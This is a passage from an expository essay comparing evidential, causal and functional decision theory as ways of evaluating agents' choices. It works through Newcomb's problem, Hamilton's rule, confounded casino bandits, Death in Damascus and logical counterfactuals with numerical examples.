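Ramsey noticed a similar asymmetry. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) discusses Ramsey's claim that a person's present choice is irrelevant, for her, to anything in the past, although to someone else "it can serve as a sign of the past". If Ramsey was right, one-boxing can give the analyst, but not the agent who is choosing, evidence that the box is full. An evidential agent should then take both boxes, but an evidential onlooker should still be glad to hear that the agent took one. Philosophers dispute Ramsey's claim, and Huttegger relies on a weaker one.

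### Does self-knowledge always screen off the act?

People do not usually feel a twinge when a predictor has put a million dollars in a box, so the philosopher Ellery Eells looked for inner evidence that a rational agent would always have. Something about the agent must have allowed the predictor to foresee her choice. Eells argued that if she is rational, this common cause of the prediction and the choice can make her choose an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. She can know what those beliefs and desires are, and once she does, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause or the money. Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of evidential decision theory, gave a similar argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation. Knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires came to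 be called a "metatickle".

David Lewis accepted that the argument shows a fully rational agent won't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to a partly rational agent, whose choices may depend on something besides her beliefs and desires, or who may be unable to tell how strong those are. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory also makes demands that real people can't meet, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories as guides, which doesn't require that everyone can follow them.

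That is a fair defense of the theory as a guide, but it doesn't help an analyst assessing agents who don't use the theory. The thousand habitual agents have no deliberation to reflect on, and their slips do not come from their beliefs or desires. The analyst herself has to supply any knowledge that would screen off their acts.

Even a fully reflective agent may not reach the result Eells hoped for. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent gradually becomes more confident that she will do whichever act currently looks better. Let g be her probability that the box is full if she takes one box, minus her probability that it is full if she takes both. The expected payoff of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by g × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the options tie when g = 0.001.

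Suppose she starts undecided, with g at 0.9. One-boxing looks much better, so she grows more confident that she will one-box. Following Eells, Skyrms lets g shrink towards zero as she becomes certain of what she will do, because her act would then give her little new evidence. But when g reaches 0.001, neither option looks better, and she stops deliberating, almost certain that she will take one box. If she had started out nearly certain that she would take both boxes, g would have been below 0.001 from the beginning, and she would have taken both. So evidential deliberation can have two outcomes, and only taking both boxes agrees with causal decision theory.

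Huttegger thinks she stops deliberating too early. When the options tie, her act would still give her a little evidence, so she has a reason to keep examining herself. In his model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other as long as they differ, including when the options tie. A small further drop in g then puts two-boxing ahead. He finds that an undecided agent always ends up two-boxing, even if she first leans strongly towards one-boxing.

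Huttegger's model assumes that self-examination eventually uncovers everything the act would reveal. This fails if the predictor knows something about how the agent chooses that she can't discover. Huttegger says an agent acts "with integrity" when her choice rests purely on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she regards as correct. If she thinks hidden factors also influence her choices, she doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, and she may end up taking one box. He regards this predicament as unusual for a decision maker, but it is normal for the agents in this discussion, since a habit or a fixed program can settle an act without the agent endorsing any rule.

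### Better acts that happen only by accident

An act can also be evidence that the agent has malfunctioned. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of its options and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it finds itself taking the better option, it has learned that something has damaged it, and it would pay a good deal to be reset.

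As an illustration, suppose a program chooses routes for a delivery van. The slow route is worth 10 and the fast route 12. The program always picks the slow route unless a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory, in which case it picks the fast route and the owner must pay a technician 5 to reset it. The evidential expected utilities are:

- slow route: 10
- fast route: 12 − 5 = 7

These figures correctly measure how good or bad it is to learn which route the van took. An owner who hears that it took the fast route has received bad news, because a repair bill is coming. But the ray caused the bill, and the fast route was still worth 2 more than the slow one. Soares and Fallenstein call such correlations spurious because they concern what could actually cause the agent to take the act and are irrelevant to what would happen if it did.

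An analyst cannot remove this correlation by conditioning on whether a ray struck. An undamaged program never takes the fast route, so she has no undamaged cases of it to average. Among undamaged programs the act has probability zero, and conditioning on it gives no answer. Conditioning worked with the habits because some agents with each habit slipped.

She could instead add randomness. Suppose rays strike once in a million runs, and the owner installs a device that switches the van to the fast route once in a thousand runs. The device then causes nearly all the fast runs, so only about one fast run in a thousand brings a repair bill, and the fast route is worth about 12 − 0.005 = 11.995. But the device has to act more often than the rays strike. If it were equally rare, half the fast runs would bring a bill, and the fast route would be worth only 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. Soares and Fallenstein consider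 inducing uncertainty about an agent's act as a partial remedy for the problem of probability zero, and find it unsatisfactory. A real device does give the right ranking, but by running something close to a randomised experiment. If the analyst only imagines the device, she is no longer evaluating the owner's actual program.

Another repair is to widen the reference class to include programs that someone designed to take the fast route. Their runs average 12, as long as these programs resemble the original in everything else that affects the result. If only companies with old, unreliable vans use them, the average will include the breakdowns. The analyst could also leave the technician's fee out of the utilities, on the grounds that the ray caused it, not the route. This is probably the most sensible repair, but she can make it only because she knows what caused the fee. The repairs that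 work all rely on some knowledge of what causes what, which evidential decision theory was supposed not to need.

### Agents selected by a message

A misleading correlation can also come from how agents come to the analyst's attention. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict perfectly whether the program would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message in just two cases: if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

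Suppose one analyst studies only programs that received the message. Those that paid lost $100 million each, and those that refused lost $150 million each because of the scandal. By her evidential evaluation, paying was better. Another analyst studies every program the researcher considered, including those that heard nothing from him. Programs disposed to pay have a 99.6% chance of losing $100 million and a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, for an average loss of $100.2 million. Programs disposed to refuse have a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, for an average loss of $0.6 million.

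Paying does nothing to prevent the scandal, and Soares and Fallenstein conclude that evidential decision theory wrongly tells the program to pay. They say Eells's defence doesn't cover this case. The program can't adopt the second analyst's reference class just because it makes refusal look better. It has read the message, and evidential decision theory requires it to use everything it knows. An outside analyst has more freedom. If she has read the program's code and knows that it pays, she can infer from the message's arrival that there was no scandal and that the $100 million bought nothing.

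### Organisms and the news about their partners

For agents that have never deliberated, an average over those that did the same act can be what an analyst needs. Evolutionary biologists, for example, compare inherited strategies by their average fitness (roughly, the number of offspring) to predict which will spread, and the organisms that carry these strategies need not choose anything.

Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argued that Jeffrey's evidential theory supplies the correct framework for this work when the strategies of interacting organisms are correlated. Consider a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The numbers are the fitness of the organism whose strategy is on the left:

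| Strategy | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If organisms meet at random, cooperators and defectors have the same chance of a cooperative partner, and defectors do better by 1. Now suppose there is some assortment. With probability r, an organism meets another of its own kind, and otherwise it meets a random member of a population in which a share p cooperates. A cooperator then has a cooperative partner with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector has one with probability (1 − r)p. The average fitnesses are:

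- cooperators: 2 × [r + (1 − r)p] = 2r + 2(1 − r)p
- defectors: 3 × (1 − r)p + 1 × [1 − (1 − r)p] = 1 + 2(1 − r)p

The difference is 2r − 1, so cooperators do better exactly when r exceeds 1/2, however common they are. For example, with r = 0.6 and half the population cooperating, cooperators average 1.6 and defectors 1.4.

These are evidential expected utilities with fitness in place of utility. The probabilities are conditional on the organism's own strategy, although its strategy doesn't affect what its partner does. In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002), Skyrms links random pairing to Savage's formula, which uses unconditional probabilities, and correlated pairing to Jeffrey's.

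The condition r > 1/2 is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain how altruism could evolve. Under the rule, an altruistic trait spreads when r × b > c, where b is what the recipient gains, c is what the altruist loses, and r measures how closely related they are. In the table, an organism that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2, whatever the partner does, so the rule requires 2r > 1. Skyrms derives the general form of the rule from Jeffrey's formula and finds that r should be the probability of meeting a cooperator given that one cooperates, minus the probability of meeting a cooperator given that one defects.

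This calculation doesn't depend on why individuals tend to meet others like themselves. Hamilton noted that altruists might settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because a gene for altruism also affects where they prefer to live. An analyst predicting which strategy will spread can treat all three cases the same way, as long as she has the right probabilities. The evidential evaluation ignores causes, which made it misleading about the van's fast route but does no harm here.

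### Counting the partner's fitness twice

Biologists often express Hamilton's idea through "inclusive fitness", which credits an organism with its effects on the fitness of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Skyrms warns against a careless version that adds a fraction of the partner's payoff to each player's own. Suppose clones play a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so the careless method adds the partner's whole payoff. Mutual cooperation now scores 6, mutual defection scores 4, and both players score 8 when one defects and the other cooperates.

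Clones always meet their own kind, so on these figures cooperators always get 3 and defectors get 2, and cooperation should spread. If we ignore this pairing, evolution should lead to a mixture, because it seems better to defect when most others cooperate and to cooperate when most others defect.

Skyrms avoids the mistake by explicitly calculating the correction to the random-meeting figures. In the earlier example, with r = 0.6 and half the population cooperating, random meeting would give cooperators an average of 1 and defectors 2. Assortment adds 0.6 for cooperators and subtracts 0.6 for defectors, giving 1.6 and 1.4 as before. On his account, old-fashioned expected fitness and properly calculated inclusive fitness give the same number.

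### Are fitness comparisons evidential or causal?

A causal evaluation gives the same threshold for r if the analyst changes the utilities. Suppose an outside intervention makes one organism cooperate and leaves its partner's behaviour unchanged. The organism loses 1 and the partner gains 2. If the analyst counts only the organism's own fitness, cooperation is worse by 1 however high r is. If she uses inclusive fitness, which adds the partner's gain weighted by r, cooperation is better by 2r − 1. An evidential evaluation by own fitness and a causal evaluation by inclusive fitness therefore give the same ranking, and an analyst can't tell from the ranking alone which one a biologist has used.

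In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens argues that this equivalence has led biologists to overlook a real difference between the inclusive fitness approach and the newer "direct fitness" approach, which they usually treat as two ways of representing one causal process. He accepts that the two are mathematically equivalent but finds the causal interpretation of direct fitness ambiguous. By analogy with causal decision theory, he argues that only inclusive fitness properly separates the causal variables involved in the evolution of altruism.

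His complaint has some force if the question is what an organism's behaviour brings about. When r is 0.6, cooperators do better on average than defectors, but a single cooperator whose partner's behaviour stayed the same would gain 1 by defecting. Cooperators do better partly because they are paired with other cooperators more often than defectors are. Skyrms's calculation is still enough to predict which strategy will spread.

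The match between the two evaluations also depends on costs and benefits being additive, which Okasha and Martens, in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, note that Hamilton's original work assumed. Suppose instead that two cooperators who meet work especially well together and get 2.5 each rather than 2. The evidential difference between cooperators and defectors becomes 2.5r − 1 + 0.5(1 − r)p, which depends on p. At r = 0.38, cooperators do worse than defectors when they make up 10% of the population, but better when they make up half of it. The causal cost of cooperating also varies, because an organism gives up 1 if its partner defects and only 0.5 if its partner cooperates, so there is no longer a single value of c to put into the rule.

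Some biologists keep Hamilton's rule exact by redefining cost and benefit. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, report the claim that the rule still holds when payoffs are not additive if cost and benefit are partial regression coefficients. Such a coefficient measures how fitness varies across the population with one factor, such as the organism's own behaviour, controlling for another, such as its partner's behaviour. It summarises how organisms fared and need not equal what any organism would lose by cooperating. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues, in *Inclusive Fitness*, likewise find that the rule's generality depends on how costs and benefits are defined, and they consider definitions from a "counterfactual method" of 1983.

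Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish a general version of Hamilton's rule that is always true, an approximate version that assumes weak selection, and a special version that needs other restrictive assumptions. The general version alone can't show that an organism did best for its inclusive fitness by cooperating, because it can hold in every population whatever an individual's act caused. If selection is weak, a causal reading of the rule may be close enough to the truth. If selection is strong and payoffs are not additive, an analyst can still tell which strategy is doing better on average, but she needs separate evidence to tell what an individual would have gained or lost by behaving differently.

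## What does a causal evaluation require of the analyst?

A causal evaluation requires the analyst to know what causes what. She can record this in a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A graph for the thousand habitual agents in Newcomb's problem needs four nodes: the habit, the act, the contents of the opaque box and the winnings. Arrows go from the habit to the act and, by way of the predictor, to the contents of the box. The act and the contents each have an arrow to the winnings.

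She then evaluates each option with Pearl's do-operation, which Soares and Fallenstein describe step by step. For one-boxing, the steps are:

1. Find the node for the act.
2. Cut every arrow that leads into it, which here means the arrow from the habit.
3. Set the node to "one box".
4. Recompute whatever lies downstream of the act, and leave everything else alone.

Setting the act doesn't change anyone's habit, so half the opaque boxes are still full. The causal expected utilities are:

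- one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The evidential figures were $990,000 and $11,000. Both evaluations average the same four payoffs, but they weight them differently. If h stands for a habit, and the sums run over the two habits, the formulas are:

E[U | a] = Σ P(h | a) · E[U | a, h]

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(h) · E[U | a, h]

Because 99% of the agents who took one box have the one-boxing habit, the evidential evaluation of one-boxing gives the full box a weight of 0.99. Half of all agents have that habit, so the causal evaluation gives the full box a weight of 0.5 for either act.

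The second formula works because the habit is the only common cause of the act and the contents of the box. An analyst who knows every agent's habit can therefore calculate the causal figures from the records, without intervening on anyone's act, as long as a few agents with each habit act against it. If she doesn't know the habits, she can't calculate those figures from the records of acts and winnings alone.

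The analyst also can't learn from records alone what causes what. Suppose half of a population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. If a gene causes both the smoking and the cancer, making someone smoke or abstain leaves their chance of cancer at 50%. On the utilities used earlier, smoking is then worth −4 and abstaining −5. If smoking causes the cancer, the same records imply that smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2.

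A graph can fit the statistics perfectly and still be the wrong one for working out the effects of an intervention. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an arrow from the decision to the prediction is an acceptable way to record that the two go together in Newcomb's problem. But that arrow isn't causal. An arrow from the prediction to the decision wouldn't be causal either, since changing the prediction wouldn't change the decision. If an analyst treated the first arrow as causal, setting the decision to "one box" in her graph would fill the box, and she would wrongly report that one-boxing is better by the causal standard.

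### Assigning acts from outside

An analyst who can't observe the common causes can run a randomised trial. She finds agents like the one she is judging, assigns each an act by coin toss, and records what they win. Random assignment has the same effect as cutting the arrow in the graph, because an agent's habit no longer affects which act it performs.

In ordinary life, a causal evaluation corrects for the kind of bias that *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes among doctors. Suppose doctors tend to prescribe an expensive drug to their richer patients, who eat better and would recover without it. The doctors' records then make the drug look more effective than it is. A trial that assigns the drug at random removes this bias, because patients' wealth no longer affects who gets it.

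A trial of Newcomb's problem needs an extra precaution. MacDermott and colleagues note that the assignment must come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. Suppose instead that the predictor finds out one assignment in ten before filling the boxes, and fills those boxes to match. The average winnings in the trial would be:

- one box: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $500,000 = $550,000
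- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $501,000 = $451,000

One-boxing now appears to be ahead by $99,000. The trial correctly measures the effect of the assignment, which sometimes changed what went into the box. But the analyst wanted to know the effect of the act, which comes too late to change the box's contents. Even a small leak reverses the result, because one-boxing comes out ahead if the predictor learns more than one assignment in a thousand.

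The simplest precaution is to toss the coin after the boxes are full. The agents must also do as they are told. If habitual two-boxers ignore an instruction to take one box, the agents who actually take one box will again be mostly habitual one-boxers, and comparing agents by what they took will bring back the correlation that the coin was meant to remove. (If the analyst assigned habits before the prediction, she would be testing the decision rule instead of the act.)

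### Where is the act in a physical agent?

To apply the do-operation, the analyst must first find the node that represents the act. This is easy in a diagram with four nodes, but Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a real agent has no such node. What we call its act arises from many transistors or neurons, and the analyst has to choose which of them to count as the act. They conclude that causal decision theory is underspecified.

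The choice of boundary can change the verdict. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat and whose options take different amounts of computation. Suppose the program that routes the delivery van is such an agent. It picks the slow route, worth 10, after a short calculation. The fast route is worth 12, but finding it would take a long calculation, with a 30% chance of overheating the computer and causing a repair that costs 10.

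If the analyst treats the program's output as the act, she sets the output to "fast" and leaves the short calculation unchanged, so the computer stays cool and the fast route is worth 12. If she treats the whole calculation as the act, the fast route is worth 12 − 0.3 × 10 = 9. She should use the first figure to decide which road was better for the van, and the second to decide whether the program did well to settle for the slow one.

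This example has two obvious places to cut, but a real computer has no natural line between calculating and acting. Soares and Fallenstein think it plausible that causal graphs could represent such cases, but say it is not yet obvious how.

The boundary of the act is harder still to draw when an agent runs on several machines. Suppose one machine sends the route to the van and another tells the depot when to expect it. If the act is only the message to the van, setting the act to "fast" brings the van to a depot where nobody is ready to unload, whereas the depot is ready if the act includes both messages.

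MacDermott and colleagues say that one must specify how to measure and how to intervene on any variable in a causal model. This is a useful test for an analyst, who must be able to say what physical change would count as making the agent act otherwise, such as altering a message on its way to the van or pushing a hand towards the other box. If the change also alters the habit that the predictor read, she is judging the rule behind the act rather than the act itself.

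### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

An analyst with the right graph and a clear boundary around the act might still be asking either of two causal questions. The first is what an act yields on average across a population, and the second is what the other act would have yielded for the agents who chose as this one did. Bareinboim and colleagues invented a casino in which the two questions have different answers.

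The casino has two slot machines. Which one a gambler is drawn to depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, though he doesn't know this. The casino does know, and its machines can detect drunkenness, so it sets the chance of winning to suit itself. The four situations are equally common:

| Situation | Machine the gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
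|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires a casino's machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and pay them to play a machine chosen at random. Both machines pay out 30% of the time on average, so the casino passes. Someone who watches the gamblers choose their own machines finds that they win only 15% of the time on either one, because they are always drawn to whichever machine is worse for them.

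Neither figure gives any reason to prefer one machine to the other. But a gambler who is about to play machine 1 must be either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. On machine 2, he would have a 50% chance of winning in the first situation and a 40% chance in the second, or 45% on average. Gamblers about to play machine 2 would likewise average 45% on machine 1, and every gambler would have a better chance of winning by switching.

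An analyst could work this out without knowing about the drink or the lights. Half the gamblers whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have played it anyway, and she has seen from watching the floor that such gamblers win 15% of the time. If x is the chance of winning for the other half, then 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × x = 30%, so x is 45%. Statisticians call this quantity the effect of treatment on the treated. With more than two machines, the subtraction no longer works in general. Bareinboim and colleagues propose instead to stop each gambler just before he plays, note which machine he was about to choose, and only then assign him one at random.

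In a second version of the casino, with different odds, the three methods give three different rankings:

| Gamblers | Wins on machine 1 | Wins on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Those who chose the machine themselves | 40% | 15% |
| Those sent to a machine at random | 35% | 37.5% |
| Those drawn to machine 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Those drawn to machine 2 | 30% | 15% |

Machine 1 looks better when we watch the floor, but machine 2 looks better in the randomised trial. The last two rows show that everyone should have played the machine they weren't drawn to.

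Bareinboim and colleagues also simulated players who learned over 1,000 turns. In the first casino, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the player's inclination won about 150 fewer times than the best possible play. Random play would be expected to do equally badly, because its chance of winning each turn is 15 percentage points lower than that of the best play. An algorithm that noted the inclination and compared following it with going against it fell short by only about 1 win. In the second casino, the first algorithm fell short by about 84 wins and the second by about 5.

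A gambler who knows his inclination can include it in an ordinary causal evaluation. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the formula, the do-operation sets the act, and the probabilities are also conditional on whatever the agent has observed. The inclination counts as an observation, and conditioning on it gives 45% for switching. The average over all gamblers is the right figure for someone who knows nothing about his inclination.

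An analyst who sees which machine a gambler chose also learns which one he was inclined to play. If she reports only the average effect, she will say that his choice of machine in the first casino made no difference, although switching would have tripled his chance of winning. She should not necessarily blame him for not switching, because a gambler who had never seen the figures had no reason to distrust his inclination.

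In Newcomb's problem the two questions have the same answer, because taking both boxes gets every agent an extra $1,000, whatever its habit.

### Death in Damascus

The casino's machines respond to drink and lights, so the gambler's choice is evidence about how much each machine will pay. In the story of the man who must go to Aleppo or Damascus, his choice is evidence about where Death is waiting. An analyst who takes account of that evidence finds that, whichever city the man chose, he would have done better to go to the other.

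In Gibbard and Harper's version, from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), the man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written in advance from reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book gives the correct city for where he will be.

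Let survival be worth 1 and death 0 as before, but let the book be right only nine times in ten for either city. A city's causal expected utility is then the probability that the book names the other one:

| What the analyst knows | Aleppo | Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| He is equally likely to go to either city | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| He has packed, and is 90% likely to go to Aleppo | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| He has gone to Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.9 |
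| He has gone to Damascus | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Between the rows, only the analyst's probabilities for what is in the book have changed. (An evidential evaluation gives each city 0.1 throughout, since going to either one is equally bad news.)

The later verdicts are true. Suppose an outsider stopped travellers at the gates of Aleppo and sent half of them to Damascus, chosen by a coin toss whose result Death could not foresee. Nine in ten of those sent to Damascus would live, and nine in ten of those allowed into Aleppo would die. Like the gamblers, the travellers would have done better to switch.

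A gambler who is usually drawn to the worse machine could profit by always playing the other one, since the machines don't respond to what he finally plays. A similar rule wouldn't help a traveller trying to avoid Death, because Death predicts where he will end up, even when he follows the rule. An analyst who judges travellers after their journeys will therefore find that almost all of them should have gone elsewhere, so her verdict can't distinguish good choices from bad ones.

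### Ratifiable options

One response is to look for an option that still looks best once the analyst knows that the agent has chosen it. Jeffrey introduced the term "ratifiable" for such options. In causal terms, an option is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has settled on it, no alternative has a higher causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable, but taking one box isn't, because an agent who has settled on one box probably has a full box in front of her and would gain $1,000 by taking the other as well. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable.

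The analyst can apply this test to an agent that never deliberates, because she only has to suppose that she has learned what the agent did and recompute the expected utilities. The test also reduces the problem of timing, because a ratifiable option never looks worse than an alternative once she knows that the agent took it.

It is less clear that passing the test makes a choice good. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an example with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. A very reliable predictor has filled the red and green boxes according to which box it expected the agent to take, while the transparent box always holds $100:

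| Box taken | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $120 | $90 | $100 |
| Green | $130 | $70 | $100 |
| Transparent | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent who takes red would probably have done better with green, and an agent who takes green would probably have done better with transparent. Only transparent is ratifiable. Yet agents who take red usually leave with $120, while those who take transparent usually leave with $100. An analyst who judged agents by ratifiability would therefore rank the poorer group higher. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agents who took red had better boxes to choose from and still took the worse of the two coloured boxes.

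### Does it help to let the agent deliberate?

Joyce has a different answer for cases like Death in Damascus. Andy Egan had argued that causal decision theory gets the wrong answer in examples where none of an agent's options is ratifiable, so that she knows she will regret whatever she chooses. Joyce replies in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that Egan misapplies the theory by making agents commit before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause.

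An agent's growing inclination is part of that information. As the man starts to favour Aleppo, he should become more confident that Death is waiting there, which makes Damascus look better. He should keep revising his probabilities until they stop changing. In the symmetrical version of the story, this happens when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either city. Each city is then worth 0.5, and he can choose either without making a mistake.

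This gives a deliberating agent a definite point from which to evaluate his options, but it doesn't help much with a man who goes to Aleppo every Friday out of habit, because he has no changing inclinations to take into account. An analyst who knows his habit is almost certain where he will go, and she would have to ignore what she knows to use a probability of one half. If she follows Joyce's advice and uses all her information, she gets about 0.1 for Aleppo and 0.9 for Damascus, which is the verdict deliberation was supposed to avoid.

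The analyst could instead ask where a deliberating agent in the man's position would have ended up, but the answer can depend on how he deliberates. In the three-box example, suppose an agent starts by thinking the three predictions equally likely. Red looks best, at about $103. If he switches entirely to whichever box looks best and treats it as the one predicted, he moves from red to green, then to transparent, and has no reason to move again. If he changes his mind gradually, he can settle on a two-thirds inclination toward red and a one-third inclination toward green, where red and green are worth $110 each and transparent is worth $100. To judge an agent who acts from habit by either result, the analyst would first have to choose a way of deliberating for him.

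The deliberating agent and an onlooker also see the choice differently when the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the coin. *Dicing with death*, which replies to an argument of Ahmed's, finds that a causal decision-maker's deliberation ends with him undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. Each city then seems to give him an even chance of survival, and the coin gives him no better. An onlooker who keeps records sees that half of those who toss the coin survive, but only a tenth of those who choose for themselves do. If she knows that a man habitually goes to Aleppo, her causal evaluation gives Damascus 0.9, the coin 0.5 minus the fee, and Aleppo 0.1. She would say that he should have paid for the coin rather than follow his habit, though going to Damascus would have been better still.

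Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, offers another reply to Egan. He argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions, and concludes that it is important to settle what options are. This brings the analyst back to the problem of finding the node for the act. She could perhaps find an intention in the man who flees to Aleppo, but the routing program may have nothing that corresponds to one, and a habit may produce an act without any intention for her to set.

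Schwarz doubts that deliberation solves the problem even for agents who can deliberate. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister is watching and will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what to do. It seems he should commit to one of the cities, although neither is ratifiable, because once he has settled on Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.4 and Damascus 0.6. Schwarz wants decision theory to tell us how to build an ideal agent, and thinks it should still give instructions when no option is ratifiable.

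The sister is no threat to the man who goes to Aleppo every Friday, because he is never unsure. He survives 40% of the time, while a man who reasons himself into perfect indecision always dies. An analyst who judges the habitual traveller just before he leaves, without knowing his habit, can call Aleppo as good as Damascus. If she knows the habit or waits until he arrives, she must conclude that Damascus was better. To compare him fairly with another traveller, she should judge both at the same stage and with the same kind of information.

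## How can a logical counterfactual be applied to an agent that runs a different algorithm?

If an analyst uses the do-operation to send a traveller to Damascus instead of Aleppo, the entry in Death's appointment book stays the same. A logical evaluation changes the entry too, because Death wrote it by working out what the traveller's decision procedure would produce. If the book is right nine times in ten, each city has a value of 0.1 under the logical evaluation, even when the analyst knows that the traveller always goes to Aleppo. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theorists waver between the cities only because they imagine a different choice without a different prediction.

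Yudkowsky and Soares state their theory for agents who follow it. Such an agent asks what would happen if "this very decision process" reached another conclusion. A man who goes to Aleppo out of habit doesn't run that process, so the analyst has to adapt the theory before she can judge him by it.

### Replacing the agent or replacing the function

An analyst can adapt the theory by imagining a functional decision theorist in the agent's place and asking what that theorist would do (the substitution reading). The analyst can also keep the agent and ask what would have happened if his own algorithm had returned something else (the own-algorithm reading).

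The two readings disagree about a pair of identical causal decision theorists who play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Since neither player's move affects the other's, both defect and get 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss twins who follow functional decision theory, not this pair, so the calculations below extend their definition and are not their own results. On the own-algorithm reading, the analyst supposes that the players' shared algorithm returns "cooperate". Both players then cooperate, and the player being judged gets 2. If the algorithm returns "defect", both defect and she gets 1. On the substitution reading, a functional decision theorist plays against a causal decision theorist, who doesn't run her algorithm and will defect whatever she does. She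 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects.

| Reading | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own algorithm returns the move | 2 | 1 |
| A functional decision theorist replaces the player | 0 | 1 |

The own-algorithm reading implies that each player's algorithm returned the worse move, while the substitution reading implies that each player did what a functional decision theorist would have done.

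Either answer could be useful to a programmer. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone who can rewrite one of two identical players, after the copying but before the game, should make it defect, since the other player will stay the same. Someone who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate, because both players will run whatever she writes.

The own-algorithm reading is a logical evaluation in the sense used so far. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it when they discuss Carl, an imaginary agent who follows causal decision theory. Carl faces a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. When they ask him what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says that he would have left with nothing. They reply that if causal decision theory predictably led him to take one box, the opaque box would have been full. They are supposing that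 Carl's own theory returns a different answer, not that he follows a different theory.

### When does the substitute arrive?

In Newcomb's problem, the substitution reading must also specify when the substitution happens. Suppose an agent follows causal decision theory and takes both boxes, and the predictor is right 95% of the time. If a functional decision theorist replaces him after the predictor has filled the boxes, the prediction was about him. The opaque box then has a 5% chance of being full, so the expected value to her is $50,000 for taking that box alone and $51,000 for taking both. If she knows about the swap, she takes both.

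If the substitute takes the agent's place before the prediction, and the predictor is just as good at predicting her, taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is still worth $51,000. So whether she endorses or rejects the agent's choice depends on when she arrives.

With the twins, the analyst must choose whether to hold fixed the other player's algorithm, as in the table, or the fact that both players have the same algorithm. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, prefers the second option, in which the twin uses whatever decision function the agent uses. A functional decision theorist would then face another functional decision theorist, and cooperating would be worth 2 and defecting 1.

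These figures match those of the own-algorithm reading, but here the analyst supposes nothing impossible. Two different people could have played this game, whereas causal decision theory could not have returned "cooperate" in it. However, she is no longer evaluating the pair she set out to judge.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar change for an agent who is still choosing. She would ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, instead of what would happen if her own function had a different output. They reject the idea because the predictor has predicted her real function. To keep the prediction accurate, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her real function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition that her own function has a different output. An outside analyst can avoid this by imagining that the swap took place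 before the prediction, but an agent facing the boxes can't, because the prediction has already been made.

### What the analyst has to supply

To use the own-algorithm reading, the analyst needs to know which function the agent implements, which other people or machines run or predict that function, and what else would change with its output. A voting example adapted from Arbital's online tutorial *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* shows how much the result depends on each of these facts.

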